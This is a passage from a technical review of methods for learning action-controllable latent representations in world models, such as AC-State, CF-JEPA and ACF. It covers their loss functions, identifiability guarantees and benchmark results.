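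In a second experiment, the learner saw nine mazes side by side, each with its own agent, but controlled only one of the agents. Some actions sent that agent back to its starting point, so random movement reached at most a quarter of the maze. AC-State used its learned states to plan routes to rarely visited places, and with 25,000 samples it found all 68 states and made no errors in the transitions between them. Agents using the other representations found 20 to 25 states. The learned state was not quite minimal, since AC-State used about 77 codes for the 68 states. When Lamb and colleagues allowed it only 50 codes, it explored 80.9% of the states and had a 25.4% error in the transitions.

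AC-State also recovered an agent's location in a simulated house while ignoring random changes in the camera's angle. I give this result less weight because the "action" the model learned to predict was the agent's next location, so its training target was already close to the information it was meant to recover.

### A gap in the guarantee, and a repair

In 2024 Levine, Stone and Zhang showed that AC-State can fail even in environments with deterministic controllable dynamics, as Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf recount in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026). The original proof treats every state as reachable from every other in exactly $D$ steps, but the stated assumption is only that the shortest route takes at most $D$. The inverse loss can distinguish two states only if the agent could have reached either one from the same starting state in the same number of steps. The nearest such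 starting state may be more than $D$ steps back. If the dynamics are periodic, there may be none, and then no finite horizon is long enough.

For example, suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a hall at every step, and its command determines whether it arrives on the left or the right. From the right side of the hall, the two commands are swapped. A representation that merges the left side of the kitchen with the left side of the hall still allows perfect one-step prediction of the command, because from either place the robot arrives on the side it was told to. After two or more random steps, the robot's final place contains no information about its first command. The inverse loss therefore permits the merger at every horizon, and the bottleneck favors it.

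The merger spoils forward prediction because the latent no longer records which room the robot is in. From the merged place, the command "right" could lead to the right side of either the hall or the kitchen. Levine, Stone and Zhang added a forward model in latent space to the multi-step inverse loss, which restores the guarantee for a broad class of environments. The longer horizon is still needed, because a latent that records only position modulo 3 satisfies a forward model perfectly.

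### The Sensorimotor World Model

Recent work has kept the combination of inverse and forward models but dropped most of the rest. Ivashkov and colleagues took LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor, removed the SIGReg term that forces the latents into a Gaussian cloud, and added a small network that predicts the action from two successive latents. For continuous actions the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\|\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\|^2+\lambda\,\|\hat a_t-a_t\|^2.$$

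Ivashkov and colleagues call the result a Sensorimotor World Model. They say that none of AC-State's guarantees carry over to it, because its inverse model covers only one step, it has no list of codes, and its states and actions are continuous.

The second term is there to prevent collapse. If the encoder gave the same latent for every image, the inverse model could do no better than predict the average action, and its error would equal the variance of the actions. An encoder that achieves a lower error cannot have collapsed completely. But the term helps only if $\lambda$ is large enough, and the right value varies a great deal between tasks. Ivashkov and colleagues used 0.1 for Two-Room and 30 for Push-T. At 0.1, planning with the model for the two-jointed arm was hardly better than chance. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) replaces the squared error with a contrastive loss and keeps one weight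 for all tasks. It also confirms that predicting actions by ordinary regression outperforms SIGReg, so the benefit doesn't depend on the exact form of the loss.

The forward loss partly replaces the bottleneck, because keeping a randomly moving distractor in the latent increases the forward error without helping to identify the action. But neither the forward loss nor the inverse loss penalises the encoder for keeping a distractor that changes predictably, such as a countdown on the television.

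Ivashkov and colleagues tested the filter on images of colored dots, some controlled by the action and others moving randomly. With one controlled dot and one random dot, the encoder had 64 dimensions available, but nearly all the variation in the latents lay along two directions, matching the two coordinates of the controlled dot. Three other arrangements, with two, four and six controllable dimensions, gave equally clean matches.

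These counts measure how widely the latents spread in each direction, so they could miss a distractor that the encoder stored at a very small scale. In a more direct test, Ivashkov and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a decoder to redraw a triangle from the latents. The triangle always moved and turned, and only the set of recorded actions differed. The decoder drew a round blur in the right place when the actions controlled only position, and a sharp triangle pointing the right way when they also controlled rotation. However, all the distractors in these tests moved randomly, which made them the easiest kind for the forward loss to remove. Byrd and colleagues later found that irrelevant rectangles could still make the model fail.

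A one-step objective also allows an encoder to give distant places the same latent. On the numbered line, for example, position modulo 3 satisfies both terms of the loss. The trained encoders did not merge places this way. In Two-Room, a linear probe recovered the agent's position almost perfectly. This is probably because networks learn to map similar images to nearby latents more easily than they learn a code that wraps around, but the objective does not require them to keep distant places separate.

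A one-step inverse loss can also neglect things the agent does control. In Push-T, the agent's own movement usually reveals the action, so the inverse model needs little information about the T-shaped block. A linear probe for the block's orientation reached an $R^2$ of 0.664, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.931 for the same architecture trained with SIGReg. With a more flexible probe, the scores were closer, at 0.882 and 0.987. Because the task involves turning the block, a representation that keeps only what reveals the action can lose information relevant to the task.

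For planning, Ivashkov and colleagues report that their model roughly matched SIGReg on three two-dimensional tasks and beat it by 84% to 59% at moving a cube with a robot gripper. The comparison somewhat favors their model, because they tuned $\lambda$ for each task using planning success but kept one weight for SIGReg, and they gave both models a single frame of history, where the original LeWorldModel used three on Push-T and the cube. Byrd and colleagues compare the two papers' published success rates. There, the Sensorimotor World Model leads by 84% to 74% on the cube and 99% to 87% in Two-Room, but trails by 83% to 96% on Push-T and 66% to 86% on the two-jointed arm.

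### What a person can read from the result

AC-State produces a graph with a node for each code and arrows showing where each action leads. The codes are numbered arbitrarily, but someone who matches a few of them to real places can read the graph as a map and check its routes.

The Sensorimotor World Model's latent is harder to read. The number of directions in which it varies suggests how many things the agent controls, and plots of those directions can look like a floor plan. In Two-Room, the wall between the rooms appears as an empty strip. But the individual coordinates need not mean anything, because inverse and forward losses together do not rule out a rotated latent (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026, *From Pixels to Factors*). The map of the single dot, for example, was rotated. For the two-jointed arm, the latent varied mainly in four directions, which fits two angles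 that each trace a circle, but both angles were spread across all four.

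## Separating what the agent controls from what it does not

A robot can't move the walls of a room, but it needs their positions to predict whether a step will succeed. An inverse loss tends to discard information about things the agent cannot change, so some methods store that information in a separate part of the latent.

Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet (2022), in *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*, built a small system of this kind. Their encoder turns each image into two blocks of numbers, $z^c$ for controllable features and $z^u$ for uncontrollable ones, and each block has its own forward model:

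$$\hat z^c_{t+1}=z^c_t+T_c(z^c_t,z^u_t,a_t),\qquad \hat z^u_{t+1}=z^u_t+T_u(z^u_t).$$

Training reduces the squared error of both predictions, but only $T_c$ receives the action. If $z^u$ contained the robot's position, $T_u$ would have to predict which way the robot was about to roll without the action. The second loss therefore penalizes encoding the position in $z^u$, which leaves only $z^c$ to encode it.

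This works only if the robot's behavior in the data is hard to predict. Kooi and colleagues used random movements. If an expert had always driven straight to the charging dock, the robot's next position would follow from its present one, and $T_u$ could predict it without being given the action.

$T_c$ takes both $z^c$ and $z^u$ as input because the walls affect where the agent ends up. Ordinary training would adjust $z^u$ to help $T_c$, which could put the agent's position back into $z^u$. A stop-gradient prevents this by keeping $T_c$'s errors from changing how the encoder computes $z^u$. When Kooi and colleagues removed the stop-gradient, the predictions of $z^c$ improved slightly, but $z^u$ became harder to interpret.

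A contrastive term prevents collapse by comparing each latent with that of another image, $\bar z$:

$$\mathcal L_H=\exp(-C_d\,\|z-\bar z\|).$$

With $C_d=15$, the value used in the first experiment, the penalty is about 0.22 for two latents 0.1 apart and about 0.0006 for two latents 0.5 apart. The term therefore pushes apart latents that nearly coincide and has almost no effect on the rest.

None of these losses prevents $z^c$ from encoding the walls. A wall that never moves is equally easy to predict with or without the action, so encoding it in $z^c$ does not increase the losses. Kooi and colleagues therefore train another network to predict $z^u$ from $z^c$, and reverse its gradient before it reaches the encoder. The encoder thus learns to remove the traces of uncontrollable features that the network learns to find in $z^c$. This adversarial term matters mainly when $z^c$ has more dimensions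 than the agent's movements require.

### From four mazes to millions

The first test used four small mazes, which can produce only 119 different images in total. Kooi and colleagues gave the latent two controllable dimensions and one uncontrollable dimension, trained on random moves without rewards, and plotted the latent of every image. The two controllable dimensions matched the agent's x-y position, and the third took different values for different wall layouts. When they replaced the contrastive term with pixel reconstruction, images with similar pixels clustered together and the forward models drifted towards predicting no change.

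The second test is a game called catcher, in which a player slides a paddle sideways to get under a ball whose fall the player cannot affect. One coordinate is enough to describe the paddle's position, but Kooi and colleagues gave $z^c$ two, to see whether the spare one would encode information about the ball. Without the adversarial term, $z^c$ did encode some. With the term, the ball's position had a negligible effect on $z^c$, and $z^u$, now a 6 × 6 grid of numbers, tracked the ball.

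The third test drew mazes at random from more than 25 million layouts, of which the training data contained about 1,000. $z^c$ collapsed, probably because two images from different mazes already differ in $z^u$, so the contrastive term no longer pushes their $z^c$ apart. Adding a second contrastive term that compares only $z^c$ prevented the collapse.

Kooi and colleagues then gave the agent the task of reaching a key in the far corner within 50 steps. A standard reward-learning algorithm using the frozen latent did about as well as one that trained the encoder and the policy together. Searching three moves ahead did better than either. The search updates only $z^c$ and holds $z^u$ fixed, which is safe because the walls don't move. The paper plots these scores as curves averaged over five training runs but doesn't give exact numbers.

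An encoder trained with a one-step inverse loss instead of the action-conditioned forward loss did poorly. In a dead end, three of the four possible moves leave the agent where it is, so an inverse model can't determine from the images before and after which of the three the agent tried. A forward model can still predict the result of each correctly.

Holding $z^u$ fixed would fail in catcher, where the ball keeps falling. *Iso-Dream* (2022) handles moving surroundings with a similar pair of branches in a reconstruction-based system. It runs the action-free branch by itself to predict ahead, so the policy can account for where the uncontrollable things are going.

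Kooi and colleagues show that their blocks are separate only with plots, and they chose the training settings by inspecting such plots. The results therefore show what the method can produce with a person's help, which may be better than what it produces by default. A poor learning rate for the encoder was enough to collapse $z^c$ or distort $z^u$. Kooi and colleagues also set the size of each block knowing roughly how many numbers it takes to describe the agent and its surroundings.

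### Splitting a 192-dimensional latent

CF-JEPA, which Byrd and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the same idea to LeWorldModel's latent of 192 numbers, assigning 128 to $z^c$ and 64 to $z^u$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{fwd}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{inv}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}+0.09\,\mathrm{SIGReg}.$$

The forward loss covers two predictors, and only the one for $z^c$ receives the action. The inverse loss applies only to $z^c$. The adversarial loss trains a network to predict the action from $z^u$ but reverses the gradient, so the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. To plan, the model compares predicted and goal latents using only $z^c$.

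This adversary keeps information about the agent out of $z^u$, whereas Kooi and colleagues use theirs to keep the background out of $z^c$. CF-JEPA has no loss term specifically for keeping the background out, so $z^c$ could encode a predictable distractor without raising the loss much, as could the Sensorimotor World Model's latent.

Byrd and colleagues tested the model on images in which two colored rectangles slid along the edges without ever covering anything the task required. They also trained all the models on images with these rectangles. The table shows the share of attempts that reached the goal.

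| Task | LeWorldModel, no distractors | Sensorimotor World Model, no distractors | CF-JEPA, no distractors | LeWorldModel, two | Sensorimotor World Model, two | CF-JEPA, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Push-T | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cube | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Two-Room | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

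Without distractors, CF-JEPA scores 25 percentage points lower than LeWorldModel on Reacher and 18 points lower on Push-T. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the inverse loss causes the gap, because the Sensorimotor World Model also has one and trails LeWorldModel by similar amounts. They took the other two models' scores without distractors from those models' own papers and measured the rest themselves.

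With two distractors, CF-JEPA clearly beats LeWorldModel on all four tasks. But the Sensorimotor World Model, which has no split, does as well as CF-JEPA on three of them. CF-JEPA does better only on Reacher, and Byrd and colleagues suggest this is because the arm is thin and fills little of the image.

The loss weights may also explain the failure with distractors. Both models need the weight on the inverse loss to be set separately for each task. For CF-JEPA, this weight $\alpha$ was 10 on Reacher and Cube and 3 on the other two tasks. For the Sensorimotor World Model, Byrd and colleagues list the same weights that Ivashkov and colleagues had tuned on images without distractors. Ivashkov and colleagues had found that the model fails on Reacher when the weight is too small. A larger weight might have prevented the failure with distractors too, but Byrd and colleagues report no such run.

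CF-JEPA scores higher on Push-T with distractors than without. Byrd and colleagues attribute this to SIGReg, which forces both blocks to carry varied information. In their account, an ordinary Push-T image contains nothing uncontrollable to put in $z^u$, so some useful information ends up there, where the planner doesn't use it. When rectangles are added as distractors, $z^u$ can encode them instead.

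Two results support this. Training with rectangles raised the $R^2$ of probes that recover the T-shaped block's pose from $z^c$, by 0.10 for position and 0.07 for angle. The model trained with rectangles also scored 0.87 on ordinary images, so the improvement comes from training and not from the test images. However, the rectangles might have improved training in some other way. Probing $z^u$ for the T-shaped block in the model trained without rectangles would test the explanation directly, but Byrd and colleagues report only probes of $z^c$.

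### More distractors, and a task that barely needs the camera

The advantage of the split is clearer with many rectangles.

| Task | Rectangles | Sensorimotor World Model | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 16 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Push-T | 32 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Push-T | 64 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Two-Room | 8 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Two-Room | 16 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Two-Room | 32 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Cube | 32 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
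| Cube | 64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Cube | 128 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Some of the Sensorimotor World Model's averages combine successful training runs with collapsed ones. On Push-T with 16 rectangles, for example, the standard deviation across runs is 0.36, as large as the average. CF-JEPA did not collapse in any run. This is better evidence for the split than the test with two rectangles, though the doubt about loss weights remains.

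The Cube results are uninformative for a different reason. In that task the model commands the gripper's position, and a separate solver works out the joint movements. Success did not change even when Byrd and colleagues covered the scene completely or moved the camera until the robot was out of view. The planner apparently needs only a meaningful latent for the goal image. If so, the Sensorimotor World Model's lead over LeWorldModel on Cube probably reflects how well it encodes goals and is weak evidence of how well it follows the robot.

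Byrd and colleagues therefore added a task in which the model commands a robot arm's joints directly and has to infer their positions from the image. With 16 rectangles, CF-JEPA brought a cube to within 6 cm of its goal in 83% of attempts, against 79% for the Sensorimotor World Model. Within 3 cm, the figures were 53% and 38%, but CF-JEPA's three training runs varied by about 14 points at that distance, so the 15-point gap is suggestive at best.

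Rectangles at the edge of the frame are also easy to tell apart from the agent. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a harder test in *World Models with Configurable Perception* by adding up to eight moving, recolored copies of the task's objects. With eight copies, LeWorldModel and similar models kept on average only 42% of their original success rate, even after training on such images. A model that also received a written description of the relevant object kept 84%, but its training required matching images without the copies.

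They did not test CF-JEPA. Splitting by controllability might handle copies of the agent in other colors, since only the agent's color would respond to the actions. If the copies were identical, an encoder that sees one image at a time could not separate the agent from them, because a single image wouldn't show which one responds to the actions.

### Can the controllable part use the walls?

Unlike Kooi and colleagues' controllable predictor, CF-JEPA's does not take $z^u$ as input. Suppose an agent tries to step right, and a wall blocks it in half of all mazes. If $z^c$ contains only the agent's position, CF-JEPA's predictor has to make the same prediction in every maze. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is half a step to the right, which is wrong in every maze.

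CF-JEPA could do better only by storing the walls in $z^c$, and 128 dimensions leave plenty of room for that. The block would then contain something the agent cannot control, but this would fit AC-State's definition, which counts anything that affects the agent's movement as part of the controllable state. Kooi and colleagues' split is closer to the everyday meaning of "controllable", but it departs from the exogenous block model, in which neither part affects the other.

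CF-JEPA's four main tasks don't show how much this matters. The wall in Two-Room seems to stay in one place, so the predictor only has to learn its position once. Byrd and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to extend their model to handle a person working beside the robot. Kooi and colleagues' design could represent a person who gets in the robot's way, because $T_c$ takes $z^u$ as input. It would still have trouble with a person who steps aside for the robot, because $T_u$ takes neither the robot's position nor its action as input.

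### Measuring how much other objects move the latent

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, published in November, measure directly how strongly a latent responds to things other than the agent. They run the same simulated scene with the agent moving or still, and with other objects moving or still. Let $z_{10}$ be the latent when only the agent moves, $z_{01}$ when only the other objects move, and $z_{00}$ when nothing does. Then

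$$E_A=\mathbb E\,\|z_{10}-z_{00}\|^2,\qquad E_B=\mathbb E\,\|z_{01}-z_{00}\|^2,$$

and the ratio $E_B/E_A$ measures relative sensitivity to everything exogenous. For LeWorldModel it was 0.38 in MiniGrid, a grid world with a wandering ball, and 0.49 and 0.09 in two driving simulators, MetaDrive and CARLA.

Shi and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained an "ego projection", a map from the full latent to a representation of the agent. The ratios fell to 0.022, 0.003 and 0.012. With a second encoder in MiniGrid, the ratio fell only from 0.42 to 0.38. The two encoders' results in MetaDrive are not independent, because both encoders start from the same trained network.

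The ratio can fall even when other objects disturb the latent more. When Shi and colleagues added supervision from true states to the second encoder's projection in MiniGrid, $E_B$ rose, but the ratio fell slightly because $E_A$ rose by more. The measure also requires a simulator that can replay a scene with each kind of motion switched on or off. Shi and colleagues' full system, FactorWorld, trains on matched scenes and state labels, so it isn't unsupervised in the way Kooi and colleagues' method is.

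An early experiment shows that insensitivity to other objects need not help planning. Shi and colleagues fixed the agent's state, its goal and 300 candidate plans, changed only the other object, and checked whether the planner still chose the same first action. The projection raised agreement from 40% to 90%. Agreement doesn't measure whether the action is a good one, since a planner that always turned left would agree every time. In a separate test of 50 episodes, the agent reached its goal 6 times with the projection and 10 times with the full latent. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

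FactorWorld predicts the agent's position, the goal and the walls explicitly, then searches for a route on the resulting map instead of relying on distances between latents. With the full latent alone, this planner succeeded in 78.8% of MiniGrid episodes, against 13.6% for a standard search. Adding the separated factors raised success to 82.4%, with a 95% interval for the gain of −0.6 to 7.8 points. Success was still 82.4% when Shi and colleagues replaced the other object's code with one from a different episode. Most of the improvement over the standard search therefore comes from the labelled map and the route search, not from separating the factors.

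The separation was also incomplete. Adding the agent's code to a probe reduced its error in predicting the other object's state by 10% to 14%.

### Subtracting what every action has in common

It is also possible to leave the latent mixed and separate only the predicted effects. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, do this by subtracting the average prediction over all actions:

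$$u(z,a)=P(z,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'}P(z,a').$$

Here $P(z,a)$ is the predicted next latent and $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions. Suppose a latent holds the robot's position and the television's brightness, and the model predicts $(-1,5)$ after "left" and $(1,5)$ after "right". The average is $(0,5)$, and subtracting it from each prediction gives $u=(-1,0)$ for left and $u=(1,0)$ for right. The brightness cancels because its predicted value is the same for both actions.

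Li and colleagues tested this on the Atari game Freeway, which has ten lanes of moving traffic. A probe recovered the traffic from their model's latent with an $R^2$ of about 0.87, but recovered none of it from $u$, which still revealed how the agent moved. The subtraction can be applied to a model that someone else has already trained. It does not remove distractors that move with the agent's actions, and Li and colleagues found that it did not improve planning in larger control tasks.

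$u$ is easy to misread because it measures each action's effect relative to the average action, not to doing nothing. If a wall blocks the step to the right, the predicted movements are −1 for left and 0 for right, which average −0.5. Subtracting this average gives −0.5 for left and +0.5 for right, so the blocked move looks like half a step to the right.

### Reading two numbers and reading 128

A person can plot a two-dimensional block directly. Kooi and colleagues draw each state as a dot, with short lines showing where the model predicts each action will lead, so a viewer can see if a line passes through a wall. Someone still has to label the axes after every training run, because their order and signs can change. For example, the first number might be the agent's x-coordinate in one run and its y-coordinate, with its sign flipped, in the next.

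Inspecting the coordinates directly becomes difficult well before 128 dimensions. When Kooi and colleagues used 16 dimensions for each block, they had to reduce them to a plot that mainly preserves which points are neighbors. Within a single maze, $z^u$ stayed similar while $z^c$ varied as the agent moved. This supports the separation between the blocks, but it doesn't give any single coordinate a meaning.

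CF-JEPA's loss doesn't give individual coordinates a meaning either, since it allows $z^c$ to be rotated just as LeWorldModel's loss allows for the whole latent. Byrd and colleagues also measured how widely the latents spread, using the participation ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the latent's principal directions. If the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions, the ratio is $k$. On Reacher without distractors it was 42 for CF-JEPA and 3.7 for the Sensorimotor World Model, although the arm has only two joint angles. SIGReg is probably responsible for most of the difference, since it rewards spreading the variance out. With two distractors, the ratio fell to 13 for CF-JEPA and to 1, the lowest possible value, for the Sensorimotor World Model.

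To see what each block contained, Byrd and colleagues trained a decoder on latents from the Reacher model. It redrew the arm well from $z^c$ but produced only a blur from $z^u$. A person therefore knows to look for the arm in $z^c$, but would need a probe to find the elbow angle within it. The blocks' names describe the losses applied during training, so they are not always a reliable guide to what the blocks contain. If Byrd and colleagues are right about Push-T, their model trained without rectangles keeps some of its information about the T-shaped object in $z^u$, even though the whole task is to push that object.

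## One latent variable for each thing the agent can change separately

A latent block can contain everything an agent controls and nothing else, but still spread each controllable thing across all its coordinates. Images alone are not enough to determine the right coordinates, but an agent can try to change one thing at a time and look for coordinates in which each change affects only one number.

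Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, turned this idea into a training objective. Each latent coordinate $f_k$ has its own policy $\pi_k$, and the pair earns a reward when the policy changes that coordinate and no other. They call the reward selectivity:

$$\mathrm{sel}(s,a,k)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{|\Delta_k|}{\sum_j|\Delta_j|}\right].$$

Here $\Delta_k=f_k(s')-f_k(s)$ is the change in coordinate $k$ from the image $s$ before action $a$ to the image $s'$ after it. The average is over the action's possible results.

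Suppose rolling forward moves the robot by 1 along one wall. If one coordinate records the robot's position along that wall and another records its position along the other wall, only the first changes, and its selectivity is 1. Rotating the latent by 45 degrees makes both coordinates change by 0.71, so each has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity therefore distinguishes two latents that allow equally good reconstructions.

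A longer paper, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), trains the encoder $f$, a decoder $g$ and the policies together to minimise

$$\mathbb E_s\big[\tfrac12\|s-g(f(s))\|^2\big]-\lambda\sum_k\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\mathrm{sel}(s,a,k)\Big].$$

The main test used a 12 × 12 image of a small square that the agent could push in four directions. The latent had four coordinates, and each policy had to increase its own coordinate, not just change it. Two coordinates came to track the square's horizontal position and two its vertical position, one for each direction of movement. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the images properly but did not separate the two positions. The method still worked when the environment replaced up to half of the agent's actions with a random action or no action. In a second test, with two handwritten digits that moved separately, training for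 selectivity without a reconstruction loss also recovered all four positions, though more slowly.

In these tests nothing moved unless the agent moved it. Suppose the latent also records the television's brightness, which changes by 3 while the robot moves by 1. The selectivity of the robot's position falls to 1/4. A policy that keeps the robot still even gives the brightness coordinate a selectivity of 1, because only brightness changes. The formula counts any change that follows an action, whether or not the action caused it. *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that the method cannot account for ambient dynamics or other agents.

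*Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (2018) added uncontrollable obstacles to the scene. In one setting, the features failed to track the controllable object's vertical position. In another, they tracked both coordinates, but the model reconstructed the object as part of the obstacles.

The method also needs a short, fixed list of things to control. A coordinate for "the position of the cup" has no clear meaning if the next room contains three cups. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) replaces the list with a continuous vector $\phi$ that represents an intended change to the latent. The policy for $\phi$ earns a reward when the actual change resembles $\phi$ more than other changes the agent might have intended. The paper shows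 that this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between the intended change and the resulting latent.

In a small maze, this version found four kinds of change, one for each direction. It put two redundant "up" actions in one cluster and didn't create a separate cluster for a diagonal move, which the clusters for down and left already covered. But Thomas and colleagues describe the training as unstable. The model often found fewer kinds of change than the environment offered, and many policies settled on a single action.

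### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), the method of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, deals with the television by comparing what follows an action with what follows doing nothing. They illustrate this with a desk lamp that has two switches, one for power and one that changes the light between warm and cold. The lamp occasionally turns on or changes color by itself.

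Suppose that when nobody touches the lamp, its power flips with probability 0.1 and its color with probability 0.2. Pressing the power switch raises the first probability to 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged. The probability that both flip is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 after a press and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 after doing nothing, a ratio of 9. The probability that only the power flips is 0.72 after a press and 0.08 after doing nothing, which is also a ratio of 9. If the power does not flip, the ratio is 1/9 whether or not the color flips, so the ratio depends only on whether the power flips.

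For the general case, let $a_0$ be the action of doing nothing. ACF assumes that every factor the agent's action leaves alone behaves as if the agent had done nothing:

$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i T(s'_i\mid s,\alpha_i),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is $a$ if the action affects factor $i$ in state $s$, and $a_0$ if it does not.

The agent sees images $x$, not factors. If images and states correspond one to one and smoothly, then $T(x'\mid x,a)=v(x')\,T(s'\mid s,a)$, where $v(x')$ corrects for how the camera stretches or squeezes the space of states. This correction doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels in the ratio, along with every unaffected factor. If $a$ affects only factor $i$, the logarithm of the ratio reduces to

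$$\log T(x'\mid x,a)-\log T(x'\mid x,a_0)=\log T(s'_i\mid s,a)-\log T(s'_i\mid s,a_0).$$

An agent can estimate the left side from images, and the right side depends on one factor of the next state. The ratio therefore depends on one coordinate of the next latent state if the latent has a coordinate for each factor, but on several if the latent is rotated.

### The summed energies and the losses

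ACF builds this structure into its dynamics model:

$$T(z'\mid z,a)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i E(z'_i,a,z)\Big).$$

Each energy $E$ is an unnormalised log probability for one coordinate of the next latent. It takes the whole current latent as input, so the model can represent a wall blocking the robot, but it sees only one coordinate of the next latent. Subtracting the energies for doing nothing gives the model's estimate of the log ratio:

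$$\log r_a=\sum_i\big[E(z'_i,a,z)-E(z'_i,a_0,z)\big].$$

The same energies appear in three main losses. The forward loss is contrastive and trains the model to pick the true next latent out of a batch:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{fwd}}=-\log\frac{\exp\sum_i E(z'_i,a,z)}{\sum_{\tilde z\in B}\exp\sum_i E(\tilde z_i,a,z)}.$$

The inverse loss trains it to identify the action, given an estimate $\pi$ of how often the agent chose each action while collecting the data:

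$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{inv}}=-\log\frac{\pi(a\mid z)\exp\sum_i E(z'_i,a,z)}{\sum_b\pi(b\mid z)\exp\sum_i E(z'_i,b,z)}.$$

The ratio loss trains a yes-or-no classifier for each action $b$, which judges whether a transition followed that action:

$$\mathcal L_r=-\sum_b\Big([b=a]\log\sigma(\log r_b+\zeta_b)+[b\ne a]\log\big(1-\sigma(\log r_b+\zeta_b)\big)\Big).$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, each bracket is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\zeta_b=\log\pi(b\mid z)/\pi(a_0\mid z)$ corrects for how often the agent chose each action.

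However, this loss does not quite estimate the ratio in the derivation, because each classifier's negative examples come from all the other actions, not only from doing nothing. Suppose the agent does nothing, presses the power switch and presses the color switch equally often, and pressing the color switch flips the color with probability 0.8. When the power has flipped, the odds that the agent pressed the power switch are 7.2 to 1 if the color stayed the same, but only 1.8 to 1 if the color flipped too. So the ideal classifier for the power switch depends on both the power and the color. The inverse loss does favor the correct ratio, so training results in a compromise between the two losses.

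### What the theorem guarantees

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, each latent coordinate is a smooth, reversible function of exactly one controllable factor. The order of the coordinates and the scale of each remain arbitrary. The images must determine the state, every factor must respond to some action in a way that differs from its natural behavior, and the energies must match the true dynamics. The fourth condition is sparsity, which means that for every action, the difference between its energies and those for doing nothing can depend on at most one coordinate of the next latent.

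The proof is based on how the log ratio responds to small changes. If an action affects only one factor, the ratio varies with that factor alone, and sparsity requires it to vary with only one latent coordinate, so that coordinate cannot depend on any other factor. If every factor has such an action, every factor gets its own coordinate. Because the set of states is connected, a coordinate cannot switch smoothly from tracking one factor to tracking another.

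The theorem relies mainly on sparsity, which it assumes of the trained model without showing that training produces it. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that the ratio loss encourages sparsity, because the classifiers compete to identify what distinguishes each action. The theorem also requires connected states, which excludes worlds with discrete positions. Only one of their four test environments, Grid2D, has continuous states.

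### Recovering the factors from images

In Grid2D an agent moves up, down, left and right. In FourRooms it also turns, and the direction it faces determines whether "forward" changes its horizontal or vertical position. In Taxi it drives a passenger to a goal, and in DoorKey it needs a key to open a door. Each training set contained 150,000 transitions, collected to cover the combinations of state and action. This coverage is much easier to get in a small simulator than in a house.

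To score a latent, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues trained a probe to predict each true factor from each single coordinate. They then matched coordinates to factors to make the diagonal of the resulting table of $R^2$ values as large as possible. An ideal latent would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. GCL, a general-purpose contrastive method, was the best baseline on the diagonal in all four environments.

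| Environment | Mean diagonal, ACF | Mean diagonal, GCL | Largest off-diagonal, ACF | Largest off-diagonal, GCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2D | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| FourRooms | 0.792 | 0.151 | 0.014 | 0.083 |
| Taxi | 0.635 | 0.532 | 0.348 | 0.526 |
| DoorKey | 0.494 | 0.402 | 0.709 | 0.457 |

ACF's most impressive result is in FourRooms, where a baseline that assumes each action always affects the same factors scored 0.000 on the diagonal. ACF lets the affected factor depend on the state. In Grid2D both methods succeed almost completely, and in Taxi and DoorKey the 95% intervals for their diagonal scores overlap.

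DoorKey is the least convincing case. The off-diagonal value of 0.709 means that some coordinate contains a lot of information about a factor matched to a different coordinate, more than the average coordinate contains about its own. The diagonal is low partly because the agent cannot move the door, so the door's position is outside what ACF is meant to capture. An earlier version of the paper by Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues includes the door's vertical position among the scored factors, and ACF fails to recover it.

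These scores include a correction for factors that naturally go together. While a passenger rides in the taxi, the two have the same position, so a coordinate that records only the taxi also helps to predict the passenger. Let $b_j$ be the $R^2$ from predicting factor $j$ using all the other true factors. The corrected score is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{corr},ij}=\frac{\max(R^2_{ij}-b_j,\,0)}{1-b_j}.$$

If $b_j=0.4$, a raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0. The formula can raise a score only if $b_j$ is negative, which means that predicting factor $j$ from the other factors is less accurate than always guessing its average. Yet ACF's mean diagonal in FourRooms rises from 0.72 to 0.792 after correction, and the paper does not explain why.

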